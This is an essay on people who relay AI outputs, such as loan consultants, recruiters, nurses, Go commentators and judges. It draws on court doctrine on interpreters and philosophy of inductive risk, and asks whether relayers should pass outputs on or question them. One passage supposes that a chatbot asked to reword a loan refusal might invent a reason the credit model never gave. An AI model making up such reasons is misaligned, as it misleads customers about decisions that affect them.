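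The recruiters then spent four months working with the AI's developers on a new automatic report. They wrote the descriptions for each score and chose the groups of high- and low-performing employees that candidates were compared with. They also had the report highlight a candidate's weak traits and suggest interview questions about them. Managers found the new report much more useful. One recruiter described managers telling candidates that "AI shows us you score low" on openness to experience, then asking about the last time they had left their comfort zone.

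However, whether a candidate scored low depended partly on which comparison group the recruiters chose. A different group could have made the same candidate look average, just as a different reference profile can change the leading reason for a refused loan. The managers saw the result as an objective finding, and the recruiters encouraged them to. One recruiter said their dream was to "let the tool speak for itself". The recruiters had added judgements that managers needed, but had hidden them in the AI's output, where they were harder to challenge than when recruiters argued for candidates in their own name. One manager who was torn over a candidate decided to hire her partly because she had the highest AI score.

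### Nurses who relayed sepsis warnings

An explainer can also admit that they don't know the model's reasons. *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report by Elish and Watkins, describes how rapid response nurses at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina worked with Sepsis Watch. This deep learning system estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, a deadly but treatable complication of infection. The nurses passed the risk scores on to doctors, who outranked them.

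*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a *WIRED* article, reports that doctors sometimes reacted with indifference or suspicion when nurses passed on the AI's score. When doctors asked why the AI had picked out a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, told the magazine.

The nurses in Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* focused on how they delivered the warnings. They used their knowledge of the team's schedules and developed new routines that made the warnings more acceptable to doctors. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because the software had disrupted how staff normally dealt with one another, and they argue that hospitals tend to overlook it.

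Sarro's answer was more honest than the loan consultants' explanations, and the hospital kept using the software, though that does not show that patients did better. An honest answer was also easier to give at the hospital than at the bank. A doctor who doubts a warning can examine the patient or order a test, so the warning can be useful even without an explanation. The bank's customer has no comparable way to check a refusal and may have only the consultant's account to rely on.

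### When pushback helps

Mayer and colleagues trace the differences between the three workplaces they studied to two conditions. When recipients regarded the explainers' expertise as special, the explainers saw AI as a threat and hid it, but when recipients doubted that expertise, the explainers displayed the AI. Whether explainers later changed their approach depended on how often they dealt with the same people. The sorters and recruiters heard repeated complaints from colleagues and responded to them. Loan consultants usually saw a customer once, and most customers deferred to them. A dissatisfied customer could go to another bank, and the consultants never learned what had been wrong with the explanation.

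All three AI tools came with some kind of explanation, whether bullet points, graphs or scores, but staff in each workplace struggled to make sense of it.

With only three workplaces, though, the effect of frequent contact is hard to separate from the effect of power. The supply chain managers and senior managers were influential colleagues. Recruiters' performance reviews depended on how many of their candidates passed the managers' interviews, so recruiters had a strong reason to listen to them. Loan customers had no such influence, and might have had little even if they had visited the bank every month. If power mattered more than contact, arranging more meetings between consultants and customers would change less than the researchers hope.

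The police case also shows that contact with recipients can make explanations worse. Intelligence officers saw their managers regularly and learned a lot from them. But these managers wanted short, confident advice, whereas the seed company's managers wanted specific details they could use. Like the sorters, the officers adapted to their recipients, and they ended up leaving out where the advice came from.

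Recipients can complain about an explanation that is vague or useless, but they can seldom tell when one is false. The supply chain managers put up with "colour" for as long as it told them what to do next. They eventually objected because the explanation was too general, not because they had discovered that it wasn't the machine's reason. Mayer and colleagues report that explanations improved, by which they mean that recipients understood and accepted decisions more readily. They did not test whether the explanations had become more accurate, and greater acceptance is a good result only if the decisions are sound.

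These researchers also did not measure whether the explainers' additions and selections led to better decisions. The police could have found out fairly easily by keeping the full list of predictions alongside the five time blocks and two locations that the intelligence officers chose, then comparing both with the crimes reported over the following week. This would have been better evidence than a prize for falling burglary rates, although the patrols would have complicated the comparison, since a patrol that deters a burglar makes a correct prediction look wrong.

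All of these systems were also predictive models that produced scores, maps or short lists, and generative AI could change the explainers' work considerably. Mayer and colleagues expect it to help experts tailor explanations to each client, but also to let clients bypass the expert by asking a language model directly. A loan consultant could now ask a chatbot to turn "unstable financial situation" into a paragraph that suits the customer, and the customer could paste the refusal letter into another chatbot. Unless the bank had connected it to the credit model, neither chatbot would have any more access to the reasons for the refusal than the consultant had. The consultant might then unknowingly pass on a reason that the chatbot had made up.

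## Telling the machine's judgement apart from the explainer's

When a consultant tells a customer "you were refused because of your payment history", the customer can't tell who or what made the decision, or where the reason came from. It might be from the credit model, from a chatbot the consultant asked for help, or from the consultant's own experience.

In his 1979 essay *Footing*, the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words. The author chooses the words and the views they express. The principal is the person or body whose position the words state and who has to stand behind them. When a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a minister, the press secretary is the animator, the speechwriter is the author and the minister is the principal.

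A loan officer is always the animator, but the author varies. If the officer reads a stock phrase off the screen, the author is whoever wrote it for the bank, though the software selected it. An officer who rewords "delinquency, 24 months" as "payment history" is partly the author, and one who invents the reason is its sole author. The bank is the principal for the refusal, since only the bank can lend the money or decline to. The principal for the reason is less clear. An officer who says "because" without giving a source appears to vouch for a claim about the model that they usually can't check. Saying "The reason on the system's report is your payment history" avoids this.

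Court interpreters also keep the witness's words separate from their own by speaking in the first person, because everyone in the room knows that "I" means the witness. Explainers have no such convention, so a customer will naturally take the machine's judgement for the officer's own. People can also make the opposite mistake, as Dutch police managers did when they credited software with advice that their own staff had written.

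### When courts treat an interpreter's words as the speaker's

American courts have had to decide when to treat an intermediary's words as those of the person they speak for. Suppose a suspect speaks through an interpreter, and a police officer who understood only the interpreter later tells the jury what the suspect said. Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement from outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts, but they make an exception when the prosecution uses a defendant's own statements against the defendant. So the judge has to decide whether the English version is the suspect's statement or the interpreter's.

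The leading case is *United States v. Nazemian*, from 1991. An undercover agent had testified about what the defendant told him through an interpreter at meetings in Paris, and the interpreter never appeared at the trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked whether the translated words could fairly count as the defendant's. Bolton (2024), in *United States v. Lucas-Hernandez*, lists the four factors it used:

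- who provided the interpreter
- whether the interpreter had a reason to slant the translation
- how well trained and how fluent the interpreter was
- whether what people did afterwards fitted the translation

If the factors are favourable, the interpreter is treated as a "language conduit" and the English words count as the defendant's. The constitutional right to confront hostile witnesses then also doesn't apply, because defendants can't claim a right to confront themselves.

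The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, rejected this reasoning in 2013. Manoucheka Charles had flown from Haiti to Miami with an altered travel document. A border officer questioned her in English through a Creole interpreter on the telephone. The officer testified at trial that Charles had admitted noticing on the plane that the document was "illegal because it didn't fit her profile". This was the only evidence that she knew about the fraud, and her lawyer could not ask the interpreter which Creole word had been translated as "illegal".

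In *United States v. Charles*, Barkett (2013) found that Charles and her interpreter had made separate statements, Charles in Creole and the interpreter in English. The officer could repeat only the English. The *Nazemian* factors might show that an interpreter was reliable, but they could not change who had said the words. Barkett also relied on a Supreme Court case about a laboratory report. A state court had excused the analyst from testifying because he was a "mere scrivener" who copied down a number from a machine, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Charles still lost her appeal, because her lawyer had not raised the objection at trial and no earlier ruling had made the error plain.

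Most courts side with *Nazemian*. The Supreme Court had not settled the matter by December 2023, when the District Court of the Virgin Islands reviewed the rulings in deciding *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez*. That court joined the majority, partly because questions such as "where were you born?" leave an interpreter little room for error. In 2024 Bolton extended the four factors to witnesses who do their own translating. The witness in her case was a border agent who had taken a two-month Spanish course and admitted he couldn't hold a conversation in Spanish. Bolton thought it "even more critical" to assess someone whose skill nobody had tested, though the conviction stood because of other evidence.

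The disagreement is narrower in practice than in theory. In a later case, the Eleventh Circuit accepted English transcripts of recorded calls without hearing from the translator, because other witnesses had vouched for the translations and faced cross-examination. The law behind *Charles* is also unsettled. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the right of confrontation comes into play when an expert supports an opinion by repeating an absent analyst's statements as true. But Alito (2025), in *Franklin v. New York*, called on the Court to reconsider the 2004 precedent on which *Charles* rests.

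Bolitho argues in *The Hearsay and Confrontation Clause Problems* that both of the majority's theories are wrong, because the conduit theory misdescribes what interpreters do and the theory that the interpreter is the defendant's agent contradicts the ordinary law of agency. It is odd to call an interpreter the suspect's agent when the police hired them.

### Is a loan officer a conduit?

The four factors are a good test of whether a customer should treat an officer's words as the system's, although courts did not design them for AI outputs.

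The bank supplies the officer, but this matters less than the government supplying an interpreter in a criminal case. The interpreter may attribute to the government's opponent something they didn't say, whereas a loan officer speaks for their own employer. American evidence rules already let courts treat an employee's statement about their work as the employer's, so if the customer sued, the bank would probably have trouble disowning the officer's reason, even if the officer had made it up. That confirms that the bank is the principal, but the customer still wouldn't know what the model did.

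Motive counts against the German loan consultants, who wanted to look indispensable, and the recruiters, who wanted to borrow the software's authority.

Skill is the factor on which most explainers fail. Even the border agent understood some of what people said to him in Spanish, but a loan officer can't read a credit model at all. The officer can read the screen, which makes them a competent conduit for "refused", and for a listed reason if they present it as the listed reason. They aren't a competent conduit for what "really" happened inside the model.

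The fourth factor is better suited to AI than to interpreting, because the bank can test the reason an officer gives by rerunning the application without the missed payment.

However, even if an officer passed on all four counts, the customer would still have a problem that Nazemian didn't. Her interpreter was relaying the words of someone who knew what she meant, but the officer is relaying the output of a model, which nobody can cross-examine. Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts evidence rules for the American federal courts, gives this in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* as the reason the hearsay rule probably doesn't fit AI outputs. One of the committee's worries is a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and doesn't know how it works.

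The committee's answer is a draft Rule 707, which would apply when someone offers an AI output without an expert witness and the output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. They would have to show that the output was based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The May 2026 version would ordinarily require an expert who could explain the system, though in exceptional circumstances convincing validation tests might be accepted instead. The committee held the draft back so that technology specialists could examine it first, and some commenters thought courts didn't need such a rule yet.

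The draft separates reporting accurately what a system produced from vouching that the system is any good, two jobs that the conduit doctrine lets courts merge. A loan officer can do the first but seldom the second. Barkett's approach therefore suits explainers better than the majority's. It treats the officer's explanation as the officer's own statement, so the customer can ask where the reason came from and whether the officer changed it. Being responsible for the explanation doesn't make the officer responsible for the refusal.

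### Naming the machine in Go commentary

Explainers may name the AI less often as people get used to it. *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026) looked for this in Korean commentary on Go, a board game in which AI overtook the best human players in 2016. Programs such as KataGo now estimate each side's chance of winning from any position and recommend a move within seconds. Commentators explain these outputs to viewers during the game.

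The study covers 609 videos from 2016 to 2025, about 1,900 hours. Kwak transcribed them automatically and searched the text for two kinds of AI talk. In explicit naming, the commentator mentions AI or a particular program. In the other kind, the commentator uses figures or graphics from the AI, such as "Black is at 83%", and may never say where they came from. In a manual check of 150 sentences picked out by the search, 145 were about AI.

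In 54 later broadcasts, mostly from television channels, the AI's win-rate graph was on screen about 98% of the time. But from 2021 on, only 2.63% of sentences on BadukTV, the one channel with videos from every period, were recognisably about AI. The table covers BadukTV, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

| Period | Sentences about AI | Share of those that name it | Sentences that name AI, out of all sentences |
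|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to 2017 | 0.38% | 76% | 0.29% |
| 2018 to 2020 | 1.35% | 45% | 0.60% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 2.63% | 54% | 1.41% |

Kwak says that commentators come to name the AI less but keep talking about its figures. As a share of AI talk, naming did fall steeply and then partly recover, mainly because commentators quoted the AI or cited a particular move it recommended. But the last column rises throughout, and BadukTV's commentators named the AI nearly five times as often in the last period as in the first. The share fell because they added a great deal of talk about percentages and graphs. The 76% in the first row is also a rough figure, since it is based on only 72 sentences.

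The way commentators talked about AI changed more clearly. During AlphaGo's first game against the champion Lee Sedol, in a match the program went on to win, one commentator said that "it might take AI longer to catch up to humans than we thought". Commentators were then assessing the AI, but they later based their commentary on its assessments, often using Korean verb endings that mark a statement as someone else's without identifying the source. A typical example is "It says to block on this side now". Viewers can tell from this phrasing that the judgement is second-hand, which they could not tell from "block on this side".

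Some commentators kept the two judgements apart in a single sentence. One said that a move would take the win rate to 55% "but a human cannot really play it that way". Viewers learn both the machine's recommendation and the expert's opinion of it. At the other extreme, a commentator points at a move that the software has highlighted and says, "This side looks good." Viewers cannot tell whether the commentator agrees with the AI or is reading it out. The search could not count such cases because they contain no keyword.

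The medium may also matter. On television, 36% of AI-related sentences named the AI without citing a figure or graphic, compared with 25% on commentators' own channels. With only seven channels, that gap could reflect a few people's habits. One commentator, Lee Hyunwook, appeared in both settings and relied on figures and graphics alone slightly more often on his own channel.

The graph may simply make it unnecessary to name the AI as the source. Kwak doubts this because commentators kept reading out win rates that viewers could already see. That reason is not very strong, since football commentators also read out the score without saying that it comes from the scoreboard. Kwak accepts that transcripts alone can't show whether commentators had changed their attitude to AI or were following a broadcasting habit.

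Some viewers identified the AI as the source when the commentator had only read out a figure. They were able to do this because they could see the graph and knew what produced it. In a small sample of 619 live-chat messages, about 20% of those sent around the time the commentator mentioned AI also mentioned it, compared with 6% at other times. Most deferred to the AI, but one viewer wrote, "So KataGo's reading really is weak."

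Go programs are also unusually reliable, so viewers lose little by treating a win rate as a fact. But at the bank, the consultant turns the screen away and the model may be wrong. Kwak warns that in finance "the algorithm estimates your risk at" can become "your risk score". The shorter phrase makes the score sound like a fact about the customer, such as their height or blood type, rather than an estimate they could dispute.

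### The interpreter's trap

Naming the system isn't always enough, because its name can make a shaky judgement seem authoritative. *Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* makes this argument about COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The "interpreter" is the judge, who has to make sense of the score and, unlike most loan officers, also makes the decision.

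The paper's argument starts from the score's reliance on stand-ins for what courts care about, such as arrests, which may not reflect actual offending well. Judges may depart from the score. But a judge who follows a high score can point to science if anyone complains, while one who releases a high-scoring defendant has to justify that personally and takes the blame if the defendant commits a crime. An after-the-fact explanation then gives the judge a tidy reason to write down, such as "prior arrests", without making the forecast any more certain, which the paper calls "accountability washing".

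Suppose that 60 of every 100 defendants with a certain risk score go on to reoffend. "High risk because of prior arrests" sounds like a finding about the individual defendant. "About 60 in 100 people with this score reoffend, and prior arrests raised this defendant's score" gives the same reason and keeps the uncertainty. Much of the problem is what the explainer leaves out, and a probation officer who puts the score in a report could include the reoffending rate too.

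This makes the paper's main remedy less convincing. It recommends "glass-box" models, which are simple enough for people to follow, and a real right to contest the result. But the points-based credit score was that simple, and its reasons could still make an uncertain forecast of repayment sound settled. The paper treats simple models as necessary but not sufficient. It also undervalues explanations. A defendant who is told the reason was "prior arrests" can check whether the record is correct, just as a borrower can look for proof of a payment. But the reason doesn't show whether arrests should count at all.

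The paper uses a case study to develop a concept, so it doesn't measure how judges behave. Other evidence supports part of its argument. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. A judge there can't defend a sentence by citing the score alone, but could always find the other reasons after deciding on it.

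A 2011 Kentucky law made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that releases rose only a little and that judges drifted back towards their old habits. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to defer to scores. It does fit the part of the argument about blame, because most of those scores favoured release, and a judge takes a greater personal risk by releasing someone than by detaining them. If fear of blame does make judges defer to scores, it probably affects those who face a high score more than those who face a low one.

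Neither example shows that explanations make judges more likely to follow a bad score. To test this, researchers could give some judges a score alone and others the same score with a reason, and include cases where the score was badly wrong. If the judges given reasons followed the bad scores more often, the paper would be right about its central claim.

### Does a human messenger change trust?

Experiments give only indirect answers. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 2019) found that people were more reluctant to accept care from an AI than from a human provider, but not when the AI supported a doctor who made the decision. That experiment changed who decided, though, so a loan officer who only relays an AI's decision might not reassure anyone.

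In *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human* (2023), Garvey, Kim and Duhachek found that consumers responded better to a disappointing offer when it came from an AI agent than from a person, and better to a pleasing offer when it came from a person. They attributed stronger intentions to the person, whether selfish or generous. A borrower may likewise suspect a loan officer of ill will over a refusal the officer had no part in. If so, telling the borrower that the system made the decision could be kinder as well as more accurate.

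Explainers who name the machine as the source of a judgement may lose people's respect or trust. Shaffer and colleagues reported in 2013 that people thought less of a doctor who used a computerised diagnostic aid than of one who worked unaided, but didn't think less of one who consulted an expert colleague. Schilke and Reimann found much the same in 2025 across 13 experiments. People who disclosed that they had used AI lost trust, but they lost more if somebody else exposed them. The German consultants' secrecy therefore made some sense as long as customers didn't find out.

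None of these experiments held an AI output constant and changed only the messenger. A bank could do that by showing some customers the result on a screen and having an officer read the same words to others. With a third group, the officer would give both the system's reason and the officer's own opinion, and say clearly which is which. Some of the results should contain a mistake that the customer could spot, such as a missed payment that never happened. Otherwise the bank would learn which messenger customers trust most, but not whether any of them helps customers notice the system's mistakes.

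## The arguments for relaying and for criticising

A loan officer who tells a customer "the system refused you, but I think it made a mistake" distinguishes the system's judgement from their own. Whether the officer should voice that doubt is a separate question. The arguments for speaking up and for staying silent both combine claims about what people owe one another with claims about how well people spot a machine's mistakes, and these are easier to assess separately.

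### The argument for relaying

1. Recipients are entitled to know what the system produced.
2. The authority to decide belongs to the deployer, not the explainer.
3. Explainers' own judgement is less accurate and less consistent than the system's.
4. Deployers should treat like cases alike, and explainers who intervene in some cases but not others prevent this.
5. Therefore explainers should pass outputs on without questioning them.

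Few people would dispute that customers are entitled to be told an AI's output, and the German loan consultants who invented reasons violated that entitlement. But a customer who hears the officer's doubts along with the refusal has still been told the output. Explainers can therefore respect the entitlement and add criticism, as long as they don't hide or replace the output.

The deployer's authority is a better reason for restraint, because front-line staff can shift the overall results by changing a few decisions. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment office where an algorithm recommends training for some jobseekers. Senior officials choose the algorithm to balance several goals, such as raising employment and treating groups equally, and caseworkers make the final decisions. The researchers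 simulated this arrangement with an old dataset of Boston house prices. In the simulation, staff who could change just 1% of decisions could make the results fit a wide range of priorities that the officials had not chosen.

Changes that were each correct could also do damage together. When simulated staff corrected decisions to match the recorded answers, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but the decisions depended more on attributes that were supposed to be irrelevant, such as the proportion of Black residents. The original model was less accurate than a coin toss, so the simulation illustrates the risk without showing how large it is in a real office. This risk is a good argument against officers quietly reversing decisions, but an officer who reports a doubt leaves the decision with the bank. If the bank wants to lend to people who repay, it presumably also wants to know when its records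 are wrong.

Researchers have the most evidence on the third premise. American bail judges often see a risk score with a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, which they may override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies one mid-Atlantic city. Judges there overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

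The researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that lenient judges would not look careless merely for releasing more people. The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin to choose their overrides. The weaker judges were also inconsistent. After they heard about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, their release rates fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the following work periods.

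Experiments with newer AI show a similar pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers with only small human checks, but the team's 2024 analysis of mostly older systems had reached the same conclusion. In that analysis, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combining person and AI helped when the person was the better judge and hurt when the AI was.

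All this is a strong argument against explainers who replace the system's judgement with their own, but a much weaker one against those who only flag doubts. To flag a doubt, an explainer has to identify a group of cases in which errors are unusually common, but doesn't have to be more accurate than the system overall.

Uneven intervention can also be unfair. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that judges differed in how far they followed recommendations for lenient bail. As a result, the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, cites sentencing research in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. Similarly, loan officers could easily speak up more often for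 customers they like.

However, an algorithm can treat cases alike only on the basis of what its records show. If two applicants' files each show a missed payment, but one of them actually paid on time, a credit model has no way to distinguish them, and treating them the same is unfair to the one who paid. A bank can also make flagging more even-handed by telling all its officers to look for the same signs and send their doubts to the same reviewers.

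The premises are therefore mostly true, but they show only that explainers shouldn't hide, replace or reverse outputs, not that explainers shouldn't question them.

### The argument for criticising

1. Some errors are visible only to the person who deals with the case.
2. Recipients cannot detect these errors themselves.
3. Someone who knowingly passes on a serious error shares responsibility for the harm.
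4. Explainers detect errors often enough for their criticism to help.
5. Therefore explainers should question outputs that they believe are seriously wrong.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a social worker deciding whether to investigate a couple for neglecting their one-year-old. A relative had reported a filthy house and cocaine use, and the couple's records showed past drug problems. But a visitor found things that anyone relying on the records would have missed. The house was clean, the mother had been sober for a year, and the father had a job but said he was using drugs again.

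Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for this kind of knowledge on a larger scale. At Georgia State University, software flagged at-risk students, and five specially trained advisers chose among 20 kinds of help, such as changing a timetable or seeing a careers counsellor. The researchers tested whether the advisers' choices were still related to how students later fared after accounting for the information an algorithm could have used. If so, the advisers had probably noticed something beyond that information. The relationship held for five kinds of help, and from these the researchers estimated that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions may have drawn on such knowledge. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances.

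The test can't show that the help was any good. An adviser who learned that a student was in trouble and recommended something useless could also pass. The researchers also had no record of the software's past predictions. Their study is decent evidence that advisers had information the software lacked, but not that they corrected its mistakes.

Knowing more doesn't always lead to better decisions. In a survey, the bail judges who beat the algorithm said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues also found in the court records that the weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. A loan officer who doubts a refusal should therefore check that the doubt is based on evidence, such as a receipt for the supposedly missed payment, rather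 than on a pleasant conversation with the customer.

Some criticisms are also too convenient. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much emphasis on the past. They may often have been right, but one could make the same criticism of almost any score based on records.

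The premise about recipients is only partly true, since a customer who hears the system's reason can recognise that a missed payment it cites never happened. But an officer might notice that the same odd reason has appeared in ten other refusals this month, which the customer can't know. So a clear account of the system's reason may help more than criticism when the mistake is about the customer's own life. The officer's doubts matter most for errors that recur across many cases or take professional knowledge to recognise.

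Most people would accept the premise about responsibility in a clear case. A pharmacist who hands over a dose they know to be lethal can't excuse it by saying that a doctor wrote the prescription. Supporters of allyship would also blame intermediaries for the advantage their silence gives an institution, but the argument here doesn't need that claim. The word "knowingly" is a problem for the argument, because loan officers rarely know that a refusal is wrong. They suspect it, and have to decide how strong the suspicion must be before they say so.

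### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar decision since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, opposed the common view that scientists should say what the evidence shows and leave ethical judgements to others. He argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people need much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of an ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

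If Rudner is right, an officer who says "the decision looks fine to me" has also made a judgement about acceptable risk. The officer's threshold for speaking up should then vary with the stakes. Suppose a review costs $20, a wrongful refusal costs the customer $500 and reviewers never make mistakes. A 4% chance of error would justify a review, because 4% of $500 is $20. If the wrongful refusal cost the customer only $40, the chance of error would have to be 50%. An officer who applies the same threshold to mortgages and store cards will therefore question too few mortgage decisions or too many store card decisions.

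Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. This makes it probable that the whole batch is safe, perhaps probable enough to use it on pet monkeys but not on children. The laboratory can't give one verdict that suits both the vet and the doctor. If it reports the probability instead, each of them can decide.

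This is the best philosophical case for relaying, but it would require explainers to say more than they usually do. A credit model that returns "refused" has typically compared a probability with a cut-off, which someone at the bank chose by weighing bad loans against lost customers. On Jeffrey's view, the officer should report the estimated risk as well as the verdict, if the bank supplies it. The officer could also quantify a doubt, for instance by saying that about a quarter of the refusals they question turn out to be mistakes. Jeffrey's position therefore permits criticism, as long as explainers say how likely an error is and leave the decision to someone else.

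Research on bail suggests that judges respond differently to a probability and a verdict. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail by 30–40% in marginal cases, and Albright thinks they may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If so, an explainer who turns a score into advice simplifies it but may also reduce the liability of the person deciding.

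Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted, though, that his view required a satisfactory theory of probability and bore little resemblance to ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without giving their probabilities. Explainers have a more practical problem because nobody tracks how often their doubts are right, so few of them know.

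In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argued that value judgements enter long before anyone reports a result. One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists gave rats dioxins, a type of pollutant, and checked their livers for tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and got different counts. In 1990 seven experts couldn't agree on how to classify some of the slides and decided by majority vote. If pathologists class borderline growths as harmless, they may leave the public exposed to a dangerous chemical, but if they class them as cancerous, they may impose needless costs on industry. Regulators who see only the totals can't undo that choice.

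Credit records involve similar choices. If a customer pays on the due date and the money arrives a day later, someone has to decide whether that counts as late. An officer who accurately relays a risk of 32% also passes on that decision, and could at least mention it to a customer whose payment was borderline.

Defenders of Jeffrey could reply that the pathologists should have reported the borderline slides as borderline, and philosophers still disagree about whether Douglas has answered him. Her point about responsibility may matter more for explainers. She holds scientists responsible for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong because people treat their statements as authoritative, and customers rely on loan officers in much the same way. That responsibility covers mistaken criticism as well as mistaken relaying, since an officer who wrongly blames the system may lead a customer to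 file a pointless appeal.

### How often people catch the errors

The weakest premise is that explainers detect errors often enough. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

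In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. The advice led them to change their minds 67 times about which side of a 25% threshold a sample fell on, correcting 29 mistakes and introducing 38. People can also be too sceptical. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from both the US Military Academy and the general public rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

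Sometimes an AI makes few errors that people could catch. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with the language model GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. On questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better at overriding wrong ones. GPT-5-mini is weak by current standards, so people would probably catch even fewer of a newer model's errors on questions like these. But the participants had no inside information, whereas a loan officer may have the customer's receipt.

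Field evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

### Reversing decisions or flagging them

Whether such imperfect detection helps depends on what explainers do with their doubts. Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. An officer doubts 30 of the wrong decisions and 95 of the 950 right ones. The officer is fairly good at spotting errors, doubting 60% of the wrong decisions and only 10% of the right ones. But because right decisions are so much more common, only 30 of the 125 doubts, or 24%, are justified.

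| What happens to the 125 doubted decisions | Errors among them | Errors the officer never doubted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stand | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| The officer silently reverses them all | 95 | 20 | 115 |
| A reviewer who is right 90% of the time decides | 12.5 on average | 20 | 32.5 on average |

Silently reversing the outputs the officer doubts more than doubles the number of errors. It would reduce errors only if more than half of the officer's doubts were justified. Flagging the same doubts to the reviewer removes about a third of the errors.

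The reviewer in this example is less accurate than the system, which is right 95% of the time. If the bank sent all 1,000 decisions to someone who is right 90% of the time, it would end up with 100 errors instead of 50. The reviewer helps only because errors are nearly five times as common among the doubted decisions as among all decisions. People can therefore improve the results of a system that is more accurate than they are, so the third premise for relaying doesn't rule out criticism.

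If the reviewer is right in a share *r* of the 125 cases, flagging leaves 20 + 125 × (1 − *r*) errors, which is fewer than 50 only when *r* is above 76%. This standard is less demanding than it may look. Because 95 of the decisions were sound, a reviewer who upheld all 125 without reading the files would already be right 76% of the time, and the reviewer only has to do better than that.

The calculation assumes that the bank can only approve or refuse, so reversing a wrong decision makes it right. It also assumes that the bank follows the reviewer's verdict, that the reviewer is equally accurate on sound and unsound decisions, and that all errors are equally bad.

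Reviewers may well be better at confirming sound decisions than at overturning wrong ones. A reviewer who upheld 95% of the sound decisions but corrected only half of the wrong ones would still reduce the errors from 50 to about 40.

Unequal harms can change the answer more. Suppose the officer doubts only refusals. If a wrongful refusal does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a wrongful approval, even silently reversing all 125 refusals reduces the total harm. But flagging them to the 90% reviewer reduces it further unless the ratio is above 28, and it doesn't require the officer to deceive anyone.

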